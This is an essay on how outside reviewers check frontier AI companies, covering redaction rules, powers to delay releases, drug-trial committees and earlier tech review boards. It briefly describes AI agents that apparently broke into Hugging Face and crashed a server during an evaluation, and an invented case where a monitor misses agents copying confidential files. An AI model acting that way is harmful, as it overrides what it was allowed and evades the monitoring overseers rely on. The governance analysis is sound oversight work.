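If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a serious failure or a remark that OpenAI considered wrong. A better clause would require the company to answer within a few days and give a reason that the reviewers could publish. Reviewers can protect their sources by collecting several facts before asking the company to confirm them, and by asking it to confirm only the facts, not the conversations they came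 from.

### METR's four criteria

A reviewer who has read both versions of a company's report can tell the public whether the cuts were fair. METR used four criteria for this in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, and again in March 2026:

1. **Scope:** what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** does METR agree with the reasons the company gave in public?
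3. **Balance:** do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality:** does any of the removed material bear on a substantive disagreement between METR and the company?

In March, METR reviewed the five cuts Anthropic had made to its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had marked each cut with a footnote, giving "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four and "public safety reasons" for the fifth. METR pointed out that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the fifth label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought that publishing any of the passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one could have been published with little harm. The removed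 material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

This is a good model for other review bodies. Someone who had seen the cuts told readers that they were minor, and METR's quibbles about the labels suggest that it had checked each one.

METR examined only the passages Anthropic had cut from the report, not what Anthropic told it privately and never put in the report. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause in private and METR withdrew the criticism, so readers know that the explanation satisfied METR but not what it was. METR did publish another private answer, Anthropic's admission that an automated scan for bad incentives had failed on 4% of the model's training environments and that staff then checked those environments in a more basic way.

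The fourth criterion is also too narrow, because it covers only disagreements. If reviewers agree with a company because of evidence that nobody else may see, readers need to know that too. METR's November 2026 terms let it say whether any finding, favourable or not, depended significantly on redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

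### Terms to ask for

A review body negotiating its own agreement could ask for six clauses:

1. The company may request a cut only on grounds in a closed list, which excludes embarrassment and legal liability.
2. It has ten working days to make its requests, after which the reviewers may publish.
3. The reviewers mark every cut with its ground, its approximate length and the date on which it lapses.
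4. A named body outside the company's management receives the full text.
5. The reviewers may say which cuts they think unjustified and how the cuts affect their conclusions.
6. Both sides publish the agreement before the work starts.

The closed list of grounds for cuts needs precise wording. "Commercially sensitive" could let the company remove a finding that a monitor failed, since the news might drive away customers, while "information that would help a competitor build or train a model" would not. The company and the board will still disagree about some passages, and someone other than the company should settle those disputes within days.

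An expiry date works especially well for cuts made for security reasons, because a company has little reason to keep a flaw secret once it has fixed it. Anthropic fixed one monitoring fault less than 24 hours after METR identified it. Trade secrets stay sensitive for longer, but details of how a company trained a model may be worth little to rivals two years later.

Marking cuts has limits, because some cuts are hard to describe without revealing what was removed. METR found this with some of the cuts Anthropic requested. In such cases, reviewers can list, as far as they are able, the subjects they could not discuss, as METR did in November.

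The full text is most useful to people who can act on it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that in especially serious cases evaluators could also send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Whoever receives the text has to be able to protect it. METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

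Publishing the agreement at the start makes it impossible to leave the review quietly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers a clause that would let a company block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but the company would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were worst. The paper recommends guaranteeing that developers cannot block publication.

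### One finding, three reports

The following example is invented. A company says publicly that its monitoring system catches "almost all" attempts by its internal AI agents to copy confidential files. Reviewers stage 40 attempts and the system misses 12, nine of them because it stops reading an agent's work after the first hour.

Suppose first that the company must approve the text and the reviewers are not allowed to mention any cuts. They publish this: "We tested the company's monitoring system and recommended improvements." A reader can learn little from this except that a test took place, because the sentence would be true whether the system had missed 1 attempt or 39. Many readers would probably find it reassuring.

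If the company may remove any non-public information but the reviewers may describe the effect of the removals, the report could read: "We do not believe the system catches almost all attempts. This conclusion depends on the figures and the cause, which the company removed." Readers would know that the public claim is in doubt and that the company withheld the evidence. They would not know how bad the problem is, or whether the reviewers' attempts were so elaborate that no real agent would make them. They would have to trust the reviewers, much as readers of METR's November assessment had to.

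Under the six clauses, the reviewers could write: "The system missed 12 of 40 attempts. Nine of the misses had the same cause [one sentence removed for security until March 1]." Readers can work out that the system missed 30% of attempts, with a margin of error from about 18% to 45%, so "almost all" was wrong. Fully fixing the shared fault would still have left 3 misses in 40, so the company has more than one thing to fix. An attacker learns that the system has a weakness, but not that it stops reading after an hour.

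## What power a review body has over a release

Even after the fullest of those three reports, the company could keep using its monitoring system and release a model that depends on it. Whether anyone can stop the company depends on the reviewers' authority. The table shows six degrees of authority, using the same invented finding that the system missed 12 of 40 attempts to copy confidential files.

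| Authority | What the body can do with the finding | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Tell the company, which can ignore it | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI; the British and American government institutes |
| Get a written answer | Make the company state what it will fix and why it rejects the rest | Rare; OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting some advice on gpt-oss, but by choice |
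| Publish | Tell the public, subject to the company's cuts | METR at Anthropic; Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
| Refer to directors | Put the finding before people who can overrule management | Transluce at OpenAI |
| Delay | Hold back the release until the company fixes the system | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Forbid | Refuse the release for as long as the body sees fit | On paper, OpenAI's committee; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in one special case |

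A review body can have one of these powers but lack a weaker one. For example, METR can publish its verdict on an Anthropic risk report, but Anthropic does not have to respond. This would be easy to change. A company could be required to state within two weeks what it would fix and by when. Reviewers could then check on their next visit whether it had done so, and the company would keep full control of its releases.

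The government institutes have good access to models but little authority over their release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in 2024 that the institute would receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their release. The agreements covered joint research and testing, and neither company needed the institute's permission to release a model.

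### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included Sam Altman, whose decisions the committee was supposed to examine. After 90 days the committee recommended independent oversight, and OpenAI reorganised it without Altman.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and still held the post in September 2026. The others were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent they could be when all four were also OpenAI directors, unlike the members of Meta's Oversight Board, who hold no other post at Meta.

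Under the 2024 arrangement, management briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee also approves OpenAI's rules for launches and can, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. OpenAI (2025) later described the power to delay as the committee's own. OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations to the company's leaders.

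The committee's powers became much firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have objected. They agreed not to in return for a list of commitments. According to the California Attorney General (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), these include the following:

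- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the new company.
- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is below OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

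The power to halt the release of a model that falls below the thresholds is especially useful because thresholds can be badly set, and a company can word them so that no model ever crosses one. The committee can object without showing that OpenAI broke its own rules.

OpenAI also has to notify the California attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and it cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes. By comparison, Anthropic can rewrite its scaling policy with the approval of its own board. But OpenAI's agreement mainly protects the committee's right to decide. If the committee approved a dangerous model after an honest discussion, the attorney general would probably struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the agreement.

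### How the committee has used its power

The best public evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that quotes the testimony, counts the commitment on halting releases as met, even though its authors work for two advocacy groups and have criticised OpenAI's restructuring. Kolter's account is also the clearest sign so far that a review body at a leading AI company has held up a release. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The account also does not show what would happen if OpenAI's management refused a request from the committee, which it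 apparently has never done.

The Hugging Face break-in raised harder questions about the committee because it involved models in training and testing rather than a release. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity by the agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

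Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. Its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could arguably have stopped the evaluations. But OpenAI has not published the contract that would show which actions count as "safety and security" and need the committee's approval. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

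The committee may also lack the means to investigate on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second nonprofit-only director by late October, but the two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation, even though the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

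Transluce's pilot could give the committee evidence that does not come from management, including results on unreleased models. If OpenAI's alignment tests prove unreliable on one of those models, the committee could hold back that model's release until OpenAI has run better tests.

The committee is also the last resort for Transluce's disputes with OpenAI, but under the terms Transluce published, the committee does not have to answer and has no deadline if it does. A six-week pilot could end before the directors have discussed a complaint. The committee could promise to answer in writing within ten days and let Transluce report whether it kept the promise.

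### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has considerable power over who runs the company but very little over any particular model. It holds a special class of stock with no economic value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company's stock market listing in November, the stock generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

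Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*, lists the four trustees as of October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security
- Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

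A fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. He may have been an independent trustee, but a cooling-off period would remove doubt about his independence.

None of the four trustees became known for work in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body rather than a safety body. Trustees do not need the expertise to check an evaluation themselves if they can call in someone who has it. They have the power to do so, but as of August they had not used that power.

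The trust can also lose control of the board through vacancies. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as of early October. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since May, which left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the deciding vote in a tie, so his side would have won an evenly split vote on whether to stop a model.

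Outsiders have struggled to tell how secure the trust's powers are. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust or change its terms. In October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions but that its terms were undisclosed. After reading Anthropic's filing a few days later, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

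The trustees could in theory respond to a dangerous release by replacing directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's experience suggests that this would be hard. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Altman was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors responsible lost their seats. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they needed the staff and investors to accept the decision. A review body is much more likely to use a power to delay one model by two weeks, because it would risk far less.

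Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The scaling policy gives this committee no separate vote on releases. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the trust.

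The one exception is when Anthropic proceeds with a model despite high risk across the industry, and a major reason is that rivals' models already pose similar dangers. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. This is the trust's only veto under the policy, and it applies when Anthropic would be under strong commercial pressure. But management writes the risk report, so it could avoid the vote by arguing that the risk is low.

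### What Anthropic's review rules require

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report in two situations under the current version of its policy. One is when the trust asks for it. The other requires two things to be true at the same time:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

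The chief executive, the scaling officer, the board and the trust can each declare that the cuts have gone that far. Only Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, which GovAI calls "a very high bar".

This rule makes METR's disagreement with Anthropic over that threshold in November more important. Anthropic has no duty to commission a review as long as it maintains that its models have not crossed the threshold, unless the trust requests one. It has commissioned several anyway, so the rule has made little difference so far. But if relations with reviewers worsened, the company could avoid a review by insisting on the judgement that outsiders wanted to check.

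Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. They need experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and a reason to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the people who carry out the review, nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also rules out close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff, which it defines as family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes. Friendships are allowed, so METR's "strong social ties" with AI company employees would not disqualify it.

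The review also starts late. After the chief executive and scaling officer approve the report, Anthropic gives it to the board and the trust, and sends it to reviewers within a week of doing so. It then asks for public comments within 30 days, by which time customers could have been using a model for weeks. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

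The policy does not require Anthropic to respond to a bad review, correct the report or change its plans for the model. The reviewers can publish their criticisms of the report and of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they leave out confidential information. Anthropic says it intends their judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees. Opus 4.6 stayed on sale after METR's critical review in May.

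A small change would make the reviews harder to ignore. Anthropic could promise that whenever its reviewers class an issue as critical, the board and the trust will reconsider the decision, confirm or reverse it within 14 days, and publish their reasons.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 left release decisions to company staff and created no outside body that could delay a release. Google DeepMind's February version provided for review by internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework gave the final say to senior decision-makers, and xAI's assigned each risk to an internal "owner".

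A committee of directors would also be weaker at some companies than at others. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who delayed a model against his wishes could lose their seats. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for a board committee, but a committee at Meta would need the kind of protection that the attorneys general give OpenAI's committee.

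### How drug companies' evidence gets checked

Medicine has two kinds of committee that judge evidence from companies with a lot of money at stake. Neither can forbid anything, but companies and regulators usually follow their advice.

A **data monitoring committee** is a small group of doctors and statisticians who follow a clinical trial while it is running. The patients and their doctors usually do not know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. The company generally does not see the results for each group, but the committee does. It can recommend that the company continue, change or stop the trial.

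In 2006, for example, Pfizer was testing a heart drug called torcetrapib in a trial of about 15,000 people, and had spent roughly $800 million developing it. The monitoring committee found that 82 people taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer almost immediately stopped the trial and abandoned the drug.

Pfizer would have found it hard to argue with the committee, partly because such committees follow rules written before the results come in. Results vary by chance, so a committee that keeps checking them will eventually see an apparent effect that is not real. If it checks five times and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the overall risk is about 14%. The committee's charter therefore specifies when it will check the results and how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial. Many charters require less evidence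 to stop a trial early for harm than for apparent benefit.

A regulator also backs these committees. A company that continued a trial against their advice would have to justify itself to ethics boards and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can halt a trial and will later decide whether to approve the drug. In March 2021 the committee monitoring AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial told government officials that the company might have included outdated data in the results it announced. Within days, AstraZeneca lowered its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79% to 76%.

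**Drug advisory committees** meet at the end of a drug's development, when the company asks the FDA to approve it. At a public meeting, outside experts hear from the company and the FDA's staff and vote on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA then makes its own decision.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of these recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that it was usually stricter when it disagreed. Daval and colleagues (2023) put the rate at 12% for 2010 to 2021. In their data, the FDA approved 97% of drugs after a favourable vote but refused only 67% after an unfavourable one. The two rates probably differ in part because Daval and colleagues had more time to follow the drugs, and the FDA later approved some that it had first turned down.

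The best-known disagreement was over Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of the eleven committee members voted that the company's main study was not adequate primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, but the committee's public vote made the approval very difficult to defend. Three members resigned, Congress investigated, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024.

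Advisory committees, like AI reviewers, mostly cannot decide when to meet, so an authority that expects unwelcome advice can ask for it less often. Daval and colleagues found that the number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

### Applying this to AI

The FDA's advisers benefit from a legal rule that AI reviewers generally lack. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and effective, so serious doubt keeps the medicine off the market. An AI company can usually release a model unless somebody stops it, so the same doubt works in the company's favour. A review body could reverse this by contract, with the company agreeing not to release a model near a threshold until the reviewers have reported, even if their report is inconclusive.

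AI reviewers also tend to see the evidence after the company does. A developer that knows its results can retrain the model, drop a test or reinterpret a threshold before anyone else sees them. It could copy the monitoring committees by letting an outside evaluator keep a set of tests secret, run them on the version intended for release, and report to the directors and management at the same time. This would suit many automatically scored tests, but it would not work for every danger, since some tests need the company's own tools and data.

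The other lesson is to write the rules early. In summer 2026, OpenAI classed its model Astra as having critical cyber abilities. The company's safety framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level, although OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it. In August, it announced that it would update the framework and slow some of its training in the meantime. That was better than carrying on as before, but the Safety and Security Committee had no settled standard for judging whether the new safeguards were good enough.

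A charter for an AI review body could set a few conditions for recommending a delay, such as a score above an agreed level, a failure to complete the agreed tests, or a critical flaw in the company's argument. The reviewers would need to be able to add others, because new models can behave unexpectedly, but they should have to explain in writing why an unlisted problem justifies a delay.

### Should outside reviewers have a veto?

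The obvious objection to a veto is that it would slow releases. A six-week review of every new version would seriously delay a company whose rivals faced no such check. A delay can also do harm if the new model fixes a security problem in the old one.

A strict time limit on holds would address much of this. Pfizer's monitoring committee did not need months to persuade the company to stop, and the delays Kolter described did not prevent OpenAI from staying among the leading developers. If holds applied only to models close to a threshold, most models could also be released without one. But the company can still use a model internally while its release is on hold. If reviewers are worried that a model might sabotage its developer's systems, they need the power to pause internal use as well.

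Some critics would also object that reviewers such as METR and Transluce are unelected and unaccountable, and that a veto would let a few specialists withhold a product from hundreds of millions of people. Company executives are unelected too, but that doesn't justify creating a second group that answers to no one. Reviewers should have to publish their reasons for a hold and defend them before someone who can overrule them. OpenAI's committee does badly by this standard, because the public learned of its two formal requests only through a lawsuit.

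A review body that can stop a launch is at greater risk of capture, because a company has a strong reason to influence it and little reason to influence advisers it can ignore. The company might also value approval because it could cite it in court after an accident. Fixed terms and outside appointment would reduce the risk of capture, but the risk is hard to remove because there are few qualified evaluators. Weak bodies can be captured too, because a favourable report is good publicity even if the company could have gone ahead without it.

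Reviewers with a veto might also become too cautious. People would blame them for approving a model that helped someone cause a disaster, but the loss from blocking one that would have helped doctors or people defending computer networks is much harder to see. Critics of the FDA have made this argument about medicines for decades. It is a good reason to limit vetoes to severe harms and to require evidence of a specific problem.

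The most difficult objection to a veto over the risk of losing control of a model is that, without the settled measurements Cotra found lacking, it would depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. But a decision to release the model also depends heavily on judgement. When the evidence is unclear, the choice should be based on which mistake would be easier to correct. A company can end a two-week delay, and it can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. It cannot recall an open-weight model, so the case for a veto is strongest for open-weight models.

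For private reviewers, a limited power to delay seems better than a full veto. They could hold a release for 14 days on grounds listed in their charter, and extend the hold once if the company had not supplied the evidence they asked for. The company's directors could lift the hold early, but only by a recorded vote with published reasons. They might still override a sound objection, as the FDA did with Aduhelm, but the public would know who decided and why. A permanent ban is better left to a public authority, which can apply the same rule to every developer and is subject to court review.

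## What became of earlier review boards at technology companies

Other technology companies asked outsiders to judge their conduct before AI companies began inviting evaluators into their offices. Each of the four boards described here depended on the company it was supposed to judge, as most AI review bodies do now, although none of the four checked safety evaluations.

| Board | Its job | Members | Money | Strongest power | What happened |
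|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers | Scrutinise the company's work with British hospitals | Nine at first | £50,000 a year from the company, spent as the panel chose | Publish whatever it found | The business moved to Google after November 2018 |
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Advise on uses of AI such as face recognition | Eight | Members were unpaid | Give advice | Google closed it in April 2019, nine days after announcing it |
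| Axon's AI ethics board | Advise on police technology | Eleven at the end | Axon paid for it | Publish its advice | Nine members resigned in June 2022 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Review Meta's decisions about posts | 20 | A trust fund that Meta cannot take back | Overrule Meta on a single post | Still running |

### DeepMind Health

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health business and announced a review panel in February 2016. The main product was Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff when a patient's blood tests suggested kidney injury. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, wanted reviewers who "could be angry and critical", a phrase he repeated in Suleyman and King (2017), *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, and its members included Richard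 Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*.

Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had better terms than most AI evaluators have today. According to the panel (2017), they signed no confidentiality agreement, could talk to the press whenever they liked, and could hire any expert without the company's approval. Their only obligation was to publish a report every year. Most of them were not engineers, so they paid a security firm to test the data centre, the app and the web connection between the two. Hiring a firm is a cheap way for a panel of generalists to get technical evidence. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should do the same as DeepMind Health.

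In 2017 the panel worried that DeepMind Health did not understand how complicated hospitals' problems were. The next year, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles, including reasonable profits and avoiding monopoly power, and the company agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year. The panel also complained that nobody outside the company could tell how it planned to make money.

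DeepMind Health had promised that patients' data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The panel's most important question was what would prevent Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind, from ordering DeepMind Health to break its promises. The panel recommended finding a way to keep them in force despite a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. The company's reply, King (2018), *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, praised the reviewers' "robust challenges".

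Five months later, DeepMind announced that Streams and its staff would move to Google Health, according to Royal Free London, the first hospital group to use the app. DeepMind said the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one. The panel did not publish a third annual report.

The reviewers had almost complete freedom from DeepMind Health, but they had no agreement with its parent company, Alphabet, which made the decision that mattered. A review body at an AI company with a parent should get the parent to sign its agreement too, and ask for a clause that keeps the agreement in force if the business moves.

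The panel also lacked the authority to rule on whether anyone had broken the law. Britain's privacy regulator found in 2017 that the hospital had acted illegally in transferring patients' records to DeepMind, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). That transfer had begun before the panel existed. Still, the panel's reports gave critics a dated, public list of the company's promises to compare with the move to Google.

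### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its council on March 26, 2019. The council was to advise the company on hard questions arising from its AI principles. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on April 4, before it had met.

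Schuett and colleagues attribute the council's failure to the choice of members. That was the immediate cause, but the council was also easy to close. Google had planned to keep it until the end of 2019 but had not guaranteed that term, so the company could end it with a short statement when it became embarrassing. The council never disagreed with Google about AI, so it is a poor test of whether the company would have accepted criticism.

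Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up its board in 2018 and followed the board's advice for a while. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being, although police forces were an obvious market.

Axon and its review board fell out over drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a small police trial of them. On May 24, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to station such drones in schools. Axon had not consulted the board on this plan. Members learned of it shortly before the announcement and pleaded with the company to hold back.

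Nine of the 11 members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. The board therefore had its most visible success as it collapsed, though the plan had drawn wide criticism and it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed to the pause.

Late in 2022, Axon announced a replacement for the board, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with a narrower job. Schuett and colleagues write that the council comments on only some of Axon's products and concentrates on ethics and racial equity. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the old board, worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

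Face recognition may have improved enough since 2019 to justify a trial, but the people who had set the conditions were no longer there to say whether Axon had met them. Advice a company follows voluntarily can lapse when the advisers leave, so a board should get such commitments in writing, along with the evidence needed to lift them.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when it faced public anger over privacy, hate speech and the removal of legitimate posts. Users who disagree with Meta's decision about a post can appeal to the Board, and Meta can also refer difficult cases. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020.

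Members of Meta's Oversight Board are better protected than those of the other three boards. Meta says that it cannot dismiss them, and that its employees, their spouses and former employees cannot join. An irrevocable trust holds the board's funding, so Meta cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome ruling. Meta had contributed more than $200 million by 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*, which cites the news site TheWrap.

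Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on whether a single post should stay up or come down, but when the Board recommends a change to Meta's rules or systems, Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, points out that even the rulings "technically bind no one", because they rest on the company's promise, not on law. The Board says Meta has kept that promise. One reason may be that a single post hardly affects Meta's business.

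The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. The Board agreed that Trump had broken Facebook's rules but found that those rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It made the company follow its own rules but let the company choose the new penalty, which was a two-year suspension.

#### How much Meta has changed

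In July 2026, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) reported in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board had made more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. That is about three decisions a month since the first ones in January 2021, while users submit millions of appeals.

Sources differ on how fully Meta has carried out the Oversight Board's recommendations. The board's report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them. Yoshino and Lemos write that Meta adopted about 75% "either whole or in part". Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* describes the same figure as the share that led Meta to agree to at least some changes. The weaker versions are probably safer to quote, because a recommendation counts towards the 75% even if Meta accepts only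 one part out of five. An AI review body should publish separate figures for advice that the company followed fully, partly and not at all.

Some of the changes were substantial. In 2023 the Board decided that Meta should not treat the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" as a threat, because protesters used it to mean "down with Khamenei". Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29% across the accounts the Board tracked. The Board also made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra reviews before Meta removed them, which could leave harmful posts up for weeks. Meta later reported that it was handling 90% of the cases in the queue 96% faster than before.

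Meta has been less willing to release data that would show how well its systems work. After Meta wrongly removed American posts about abortion, the Board asked it to publish regular figures on how accurately it enforces its rules on violence, but Meta has not done so. That refusal is especially relevant to AI companies, because outsiders cannot tell whether a mistake is isolated or typical without such figures.

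#### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. It also stopped searching for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and relied on users to report them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Meta made these changes without consulting the Board, and they affected far more posts than all of the Board's rulings combined.

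The Board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing about any study of their effects on human rights. It also made 17 recommendations, including one that Meta examine whether the changes would do more harm in some countries than in others. The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives* reports that Meta promised to reply within 60 days and welcomed the Board's rulings that left posts up, but did not comment on those that required removal.

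A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other advocates called on the members of Meta's Oversight Board to resign together, writing that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Board carried on, and its members can still overturn decisions and criticise the company. In September 2026 they criticised Meta's rules on AI deepfakes, as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

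The episode exposed the main weakness in the Board's design. The Board makes the final decision on whether a post stays up, but Meta writes most of the rules that the Board applies. An AI review body that makes binding decisions on whether a model has crossed a threshold would have the same problem if the company could change the threshold without consulting it. The company should have to notify the reviewers of any such change early enough for them to publish their opinion before it takes effect.

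### What the Board's members propose for AI

Several members now argue that AI companies should have something similar. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor at New York University, and Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian technology lawyer, think that effective oversight needs independent and representative overseers, standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, and public decisions. They recommend that every such body have at least the following:

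- irrevocable funding
- members with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without good cause
- members from around the world
- published decisions that give reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company changes, and a duty to act
- a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both

Yoshino and Lemos called Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust "genuinely innovative" but objected that its governing agreement was secret and that its trustees served terms of only one year. They also cited Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, who argued that nobody can enforce the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out principles for Claude.

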